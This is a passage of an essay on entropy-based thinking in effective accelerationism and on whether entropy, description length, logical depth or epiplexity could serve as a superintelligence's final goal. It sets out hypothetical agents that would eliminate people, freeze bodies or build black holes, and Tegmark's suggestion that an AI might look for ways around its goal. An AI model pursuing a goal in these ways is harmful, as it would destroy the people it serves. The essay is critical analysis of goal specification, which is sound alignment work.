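His reason for it is that we have a kind of responsibility to extend life beyond the Earth because this process produced us. But we aren't obliged to further everything that helped produce us. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs made room for large mammals, and we have no duty to let another one hit the Earth. A reader's comment under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor could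 be right about what happens to the nutrients and still have no good reason to refuse treatment.

The LessWrong post adds a different objection. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity. If physics guaranteed the growth of intelligence in the same way, there would be no need for a movement to support it, and people couldn't slow it down. Verdon's partial answer is that beliefs about the future help to bring it about, so widespread pessimism could hold growth back and optimism could speed it up. That is coherent, because a tendency can be real and still leave people a choice. But anyone who wants to remove an obstacle to growth has to explain what is wrong with the obstacle, because the tendency alone isn't a sufficient reason to remove it.

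Verdon also said that according to the laws of physics, the future will be "better and grander statistically". At most, the physics could support "grander". The LessWrong post points out that the best replicator might be a mindless machine that makes paperclips. The *Notes* had already addressed this objection by claiming that intelligences without consciousness will be at a thermodynamic disadvantage, but consciousness doesn't appear in England's equation, so the claim needs some other support.

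Some of the movement's arguments don't depend on entropy or on England's theory. Verdon says that people cooperate more when there is a growing amount to share. He also worries that governments and large companies will use AI safety as a pretext for centralising power. Human flourishing is one of e/acc's stated goals too.

### Extropy

An earlier group of technological optimists, the Extropians, took the opposite view of entropy. They formed in California around the philosopher Max More and the journal *Extropy*, which he and Tom Bell launched in 1988. They used "extropy" to mean intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to grow, and chose the word as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, not as the name of a new physical quantity. Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky took part in their mailing list.

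The Extropians and e/acc agree on most practical matters, including rapid technological progress, minds that need not be biological, expansion into space, and order that arises from free decisions rather than a central plan. The Extropians call this fighting entropy, while e/acc calls it helping the universe produce more entropy. As in the dispute between Goldstein and Yunger Halpern, one side is thinking of the order that growth creates and the other of the heat it gives off. Because the two groups support the same programme despite their opposite views of entropy, that programme can't have come from whether they consider entropy good or bad.

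Both the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, and its product recall the older movement. In October 2025 the company published a design for chips that use random thermal noise to compute. It estimated that they could match graphics processors on a simple image-generation test with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Using less energy per image also produces less entropy per image, so this selling point suits the aim of getting more done better than the aim of producing entropy. Cheaper computing may well increase total energy use by leading people to compute much more, but customers will be paying for the images rather than the entropy.

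Thermodynamics was still part of Verdon's case in the spring of 2026, when he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* lists opening segments on thermodynamics and on "Acceleration, entropy, and civilization", before the discussion moved on to open source, autonomous agents and whether to slow AI down. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, is to accelerate more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), the debate was about whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress, and who will benefit from it. Counting entropy can't determine who should own the computers, because a single company's data centre and a million home computers can draw the same power and give off the same heat.

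## Entropy and information as final goals for a superintelligence

Supporters of effective accelerationism have other aims to fall back on when a goal based on thermodynamics would lead them to do something strange. A superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, might have only its final goal. If that goal were a physical quantity, the machine would pursue it regardless of the consequences. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) looked for a final goal that would keep its meaning as the machine learned more and would also lead to a future people want. He considered entropy and several other quantities, and found none that met both conditions.

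### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark was responding to the idea of a friendly AI, a superintelligence that keeps protecting humanity and its values as it improves itself. The usual argument is that an AI will protect its present goals, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve them. Tegmark compares this to refusing a brain implant that would raise your IQ but make you want to kill the people you love.

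But an AI also has a reason to understand the world better, and in doing so it may discover that its goal makes no sense. Tegmark imagines an AI whose task is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls. He thinks "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could fail in the same way.

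Tegmark rejects entropy as something for a superintelligence to maximise, although goals stated in physical terms seem safer. Without gravity, maximising it would lead to heat death, in which everything is uniform and nothing changes. Leaving quantum effects aside, he says, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. Nearly all of those arrangements contain no stars, planets or people. Entropy has a value for such arrangements, but words like "good" and "happy" come from human evolution, so they may have no exact meaning for most of them.

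Tegmark then lists five other quantities that look definable. The table adds a simple way for an agent to score well on each. Tegmark himself raises only the last of these problems.

| Quantity to maximise | How an agent could score well |
|---|---|
| The share of all matter that belongs to one organism, such as humans | Grow human tissue in tanks |
| Causal entropy, the path entropy of possible futures | Keep every option open and never settle on one |
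| The AI's ability to predict the future | Remove whatever is hard to predict, including people |
| The computing capacity of the universe | Turn planets into computers, whatever they compute |
| The amount of consciousness | Create more conscious beings, even if they suffer |

On consciousness, he asks whether ten billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than nine billion happy ones. He concludes that we have yet to find a final goal that is "both definable and desirable". He says that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could achieve it better by eliminating us.

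### Do physical goals stay well defined?

Physical definitions are less secure than this argument suggests. In 1800, someone might have told a machine to maximise caloric, the fluid that many scientists then thought heat was made of. That goal would have failed for the same reason as the one about souls. Entropy is a safer choice than caloric, but its value depends on a coarse description, as in Jaynes's example of two kinds of argon. An AI that worked out the missing general formula for the entropy of gravity would also have to decide whether its old goal included that entropy.

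A goal can also remain usable after new discoveries, even without an exact definition. People kept making wooden tables after learning that a table is mostly empty space. A doctor can aim at a patient's health without knowing where each atom should be. The "soul" example is a special case because the AI finds that the word refers to nothing.

Vague everyday words are a bigger problem for a superintelligence than for a doctor because a superintelligence could create situations that no doctor has met, such as a patient with a computer in place of half the brain. Tegmark's point about strange arrangements is a good reason not to rely on everyday words alone, but it doesn't show that a physical quantity would be a better guide.

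Tegmark also suggests that an AI might come to find its goal banal and look for ways around it, as people do when they use contraceptives. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but Tegmark himself says that we feel loyal only to our emotional preferences. Passing on genes was therefore never people's own goal, so the example gives little reason to expect an AI to abandon a goal it has. It is better evidence that a process that selects for one goal can produce an agent with a different one.

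His claim that humans are not the optimum of any simple physical quantity doesn't depend on any of this. One way to test it is to tell a very capable agent to maximise or minimise either the world's description length or the world's entropy.

### Three strings of a million bits

Suppose the agent begins with one disk that holds a million bits. It can fill the disk with zeros, with the results of coin flips, or with a very small library. The disk has room for about 125,000 characters of uncompressed text, or perhaps three or four long stories. English text compresses to between one and two bits per character.

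| Contents of the disk | Approximate description length |
|---|---|
| Zeros | less than 1,000 bits |
| A library | 200,000 bits |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits |

An agent that maximises or minimises description length won't choose the library, because the coin flips have the longest description and the zeros the shortest. A target of exactly 200,000 bits doesn't help, because 200,000 coin flips followed by 800,000 zeros would meet it equally well.

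If the instruction covers the whole world, the contents of disks hardly matter. Warming a gram of water by one degree adds about 1.5 × 10²¹ bits to its exact description. In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) estimated that the world's heavy users of digital information recorded about 10²¹ bits a year, and that each square metre of the Earth sends about 10³⁰ bits a year into space as heat. An agent that wanted the longest possible description would gain more from warming a kettle of water than from every book ever written. For large systems, description length is almost the same as Boltzmann's entropy, so maximising one would be much like maximising the other.

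An agent told to minimise description length would prefer sameness. A thousand identical houses take hardly more bits to describe than one, and an empty field takes even fewer. The agent could wipe every disk, but that would move entropy into the surroundings as heat. If its goal covered the whole world, it would therefore face the same obstacle as an agent told to minimise entropy.

### Maximising the world's entropy

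With gravity included, the way to reach very high entropy is to make black holes. The entropy of a black hole depends on the area A of its horizon, the surface from inside which nothing can escape:

S = k c³ A / (4Għ)

Here c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A black hole with the Sun's mass would have a horizon about three kilometres in radius. According to the figures in *Black-Hole Entropy*, collapsing the Sun into one would multiply its entropy by about 10¹⁹, to 10⁷⁷ units of k.

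Black holes can produce far more entropy than anything that happens on the Earth. Over the next five billion years, the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and gives off as heat will produce about 5 × 10⁵⁴ units of entropy. The agent could produce the same amount by dropping 50,000 tonnes of rock, roughly the weight of a large ocean liner, into a black hole with the Sun's mass.

Merging black holes would raise entropy further, because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. A billion separate black holes, each as heavy as the Sun, have about 10⁸⁶ units of entropy in total, while a single black hole with their combined mass has about 10⁹⁵. *Biocosmology* (2022) reports an estimate of 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ for all the black holes in the observable universe, with the largest contribution from those of about a billion solar masses. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) finds that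 the total could be much higher if very large black holes also formed in the early universe.

*A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2009) mentions a possible upper limit of about 10¹²³ units on the universe's entropy, and says that life can exist because the universe has not reached such a limit. An agent that maximised entropy would try to reach it. The agent might keep some living things while they helped it to move stars, but they could not survive in its final state.

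### Minimising the world's entropy

The second law rules out a lasting fall in the total entropy of an isolated world. An agent told to cause one might do nothing, or it might pursue the closest achievable goal, which is to produce as little new entropy as possible.

An agent that wanted to minimize entropy production would have to stop almost everything. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, which adds about a third of a joule per kelvin of entropy to the room every second. Eight billion people produce about 3 × 10⁹ joules per kelvin each second, and the Sun produces about 9 × 10²². If the agent had the means, it would prevent far more entropy production by putting out stars than by stopping human metabolism, though the loss of sunlight would soon end most life anyway. If it killed people, their bodies would still produce entropy as they decayed, so it would have a reason to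 freeze them. Its own planning would also produce entropy, so it would try to think as little as the job allowed.

Limiting the instruction to the Earth makes it achievable, because the agent could then export entropy into space. But matter has the lowest entropy in a state like a perfect crystal near absolute zero, so the agent would cool the planet and arrange its atoms in regular rows. The four instructions lead to noise, blank disks, black holes and frozen matter.

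### Cream and coffee

Since neither extreme contains anything like a library, several researchers have looked for a quantity that is low for both simple and random things and high for things in between. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, simulated cream mixing into coffee. The initial layers and the final even mixture are both easy to describe, but the swirls that form in between are not.

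Their cup is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps a neighbouring pair of unlike cells. To estimate the entropy, they measured the size of the whole grid as a compressed file. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it and rounding the result to mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream. They then measured the compressed size of the blurred grid.

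The entropy rose and levelled off, while the complexity rose and then fell. Doubling the cup's width and height roughly quadrupled the peak entropy but only about doubled the peak complexity. The time to reach peak complexity grew in proportion to the number of cells.

In another version, the cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. Its complexity also seemed to rise and fall, but Aaronson and colleagues concluded that rounding caused this. Where the average lay close to the border between two shades, tiny fluctuations kept tipping cells from one to the other. When they used seven shades and a correction that evened out each row, the peak nearly disappeared for the independent particles but remained for the swapping ones.

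They also proved that the independent version stays simple if the blur is coarse enough. The size of the grid and the number of steps almost certainly determine its blurred picture. For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, those two numbers take about 20 bits to write down. They have not proved that the swapping version becomes complex, because the size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

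An agent that maximised this kind of complexity might stop the mixing halfway, but it could score higher by arranging the cells in a pattern that no natural mixing would produce. Suppose the blur averages squares three cells wide. The agent could divide the grid into blocks of that size and toss a coin to make each one all cream or all coffee. The cell at the centre of each block would keep its value after blurring, so a grid 100 cells wide would preserve over 1,000 bits, all of them again the results of coin tosses.

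Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on what the blur removes. They argue that blurring neighbouring cells together is a natural choice because physical interactions are local and people notice large features more easily than small ones. That defence is reasonable for studying coffee but less helpful to an agent choosing what to build. For example, a blur coarse enough to hide single letters would turn a page of small print into an even grey.

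They also considered a measure called sophistication, which needs no blurring. An object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member. A string of a million coin flips scores low because it is typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which a short program can describe. But a half-mixed cup also scores low, because a short program can describe all the likely results of mixing.

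### Logical depth

Logical depth, Bennett's measure of how much computation time a structure takes to build up, does distinguish the library from the other two strings. The zeros and the coin flips are both shallow. The library's text contains traces of a language, of its authors and of the evolution that produced them, and a program that reconstructed all this from something simpler would presumably need to run for a very long time.

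In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett defines depth more exactly. An object has depth d with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be shortened by at least s bits. Anyone who proposes a quicker history for the object must therefore assume s bits of coincidence. If s is 20, that is like guessing twenty coin flips correctly, a chance of about one in a million.

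Bennett illustrates the difference from free energy with a flask of sterile broth. Adding one bacterium hardly changes the free energy but greatly increases the depth. As the bacterium multiplies, it uses up much of the free energy, but the depth barely changes because its descendants are nearly copies of it. Without the first bacterium, the second law would still allow the broth to turn into a bacterial culture, but Bennett's slow-growth law makes such a sudden jump in depth extremely unlikely.

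In his 2013 talk, Bennett considered using logical depth as "a measure of good". This would explain why destroying the last copy of a good book is worse than destroying one of many, and it would give value to species, genomes and human thoughts. He then raised the problem that a nuclear weapon is also complex. He answered by counting the consequences of using it, since the bombing of Hiroshima destroyed memories and relationships that nobody could recover.

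Another problem was that a second happy person should add more value than a second copy of a book. Bennett replied that people's experiences hardly overlap. When an audience member asked whether the same was true of trees, he said that individuality of experience fades somewhere between humans and bacteria. His answers seem sensible, but the last one relies on a judgment about experience that the definition of depth doesn't include. He concluded that an ethics based on mathematics was possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people.

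In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye develop the idea into a moral theory for people, robots, software and extraterrestrials. Under this theory, they should all preserve organised complexity (meaning logical depth), increase it, and support whatever does either. Vidal and Delahaye say that, applied strictly, the theory would at first sight value a genius above an average person. They respond that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy, which they link to the efficiency of society as a whole.

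They also leave open how to combine the depths of different things. An agent could maximise the depth of everything taken together, but then an exact copy of a person would add almost nothing, and the agent could destroy either one with little loss of depth. If it instead added up each object's depth separately, it could raise the total by endlessly copying the deepest object it had. They also list raising the lowest depth, the highest depth, or the product of all the depths. A theory based on happiness faces the same choice, as they point out, but happiness at least gives an agent a direct reason to relieve pain. In their theory, pain matters through the damage it does to structure, and a person in misery can have as much depth as a contented one.

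A more basic problem is that long computations can be pointless. An abstract by Bennett in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the human body and the digits of pi as examples of deep objects. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) describes a row of cells that a simple rule updates repeatedly. Recording the central cell for a million steps takes around 10¹² operations, and no shortcut is known. Vidal and Delahaye themselves say that Bitcoin's blockchain, its public record of transactions, is very deep.

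A superintelligence that maximised depth could therefore fill the galaxy with computers, run some simple rule for billions of years and keep the output. It might also preserve our libraries, since they would be hard to replace, but it would have little reason to keep people around to read them. It would also have trouble checking its results. Bennett notes that proving an object is deep takes exponential effort, and that proving one is shallow is impossible.

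### Structure that an observer can learn

Epiplexity, a newer measure, treats pointless computations differently. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start with an observer who has limited computing time. Among the programs fast enough for that observer, they choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average surprise that remains when the program predicts the data

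The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The remaining surprise measures what still looks random. Suppose the best program for our library captures spelling, grammar and common phrases in 20,000 bits, and another 230,000 bits of the text remain unpredictable. The epiplexity is then 20,000 bits.

A string of zeros and a series of coin flips both have very low epiplexity, because the best program for either is short. The digits of pi also have very low epiplexity, because an observer with enough time can calculate them with a short program, and one without enough time may as well treat them as coin flips. Epiplexity therefore avoids one of the stranger results of logical depth.

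But the score depends on the observer. To a reader without the key, an encrypted library looks like coin flips and has almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues designed the measure to help choose training data for AI, and they stress that it doesn't indicate whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. The Game of Life is a simulation in which simple rules switch cells on and off. It produces small moving patterns called gliders, which an observer with limited computing time can learn to predict. A superintelligence told to maximise epiplexity could produce endless worlds of such patterns that benefit nobody. Telling it which structures matter would help, but someone would have to choose them, just as someone has to choose the function when measuring functional information.

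### Recent proposals for alignment

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives entropy a positive role in making AI share human values. He argues that living things draw their motivation from random fluctuations in their bodies, which their structure shapes into action. Digital computers suppress such fluctuations to run programs correctly, so he thinks AI systems on ordinary computers have no real desires and can only appear to share ours. In his view, a machine could truly value something only if physical noise in its hardware were part of its thinking.

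Kiefer says this kind of motivation is necessary for genuine alignment, but he doubts it is sufficient, because by his account "plankton are deeply aligned with human beings". Agreement on particular goals would also depend on culture, learning and a comparable scale of agency, so entropy doesn't supply the values people would want the machine to share. He hopes that an agent without rigid attachments would resemble the wise and reflective side of humanity, but such an agent's concern for people might not be firm either. He also says that, on the largest scale, the tendency towards entropy ends in thermodynamic equilibrium, the heat death that led Tegmark to reject entropy as a goal.

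Zenil proposes an ethics for general AI based on organised complexity, but adds that AI should adopt only a framework that humans are willing to adopt. That condition protects people more than the measure of complexity does, because they could refuse a future full of pointless computations.

People on internet forums have also proposed aligning AI by having it reduce entropy, which they equate with suffering, waste and social disorder. Some add absolute rules against killing anyone or letting one person suffer for the benefit of the rest. These rules would provide most of the protection if anyone could build them in, but they are moral rules that don't follow from the second law of thermodynamics, since a murder and a rescue can give off the same amount of heat. Some also claim that a lie takes more and more energy to maintain, so honesty will eventually prevail. But a false sentence takes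 up no more memory than a true one of the same length, and erasing either takes the same minimum energy.
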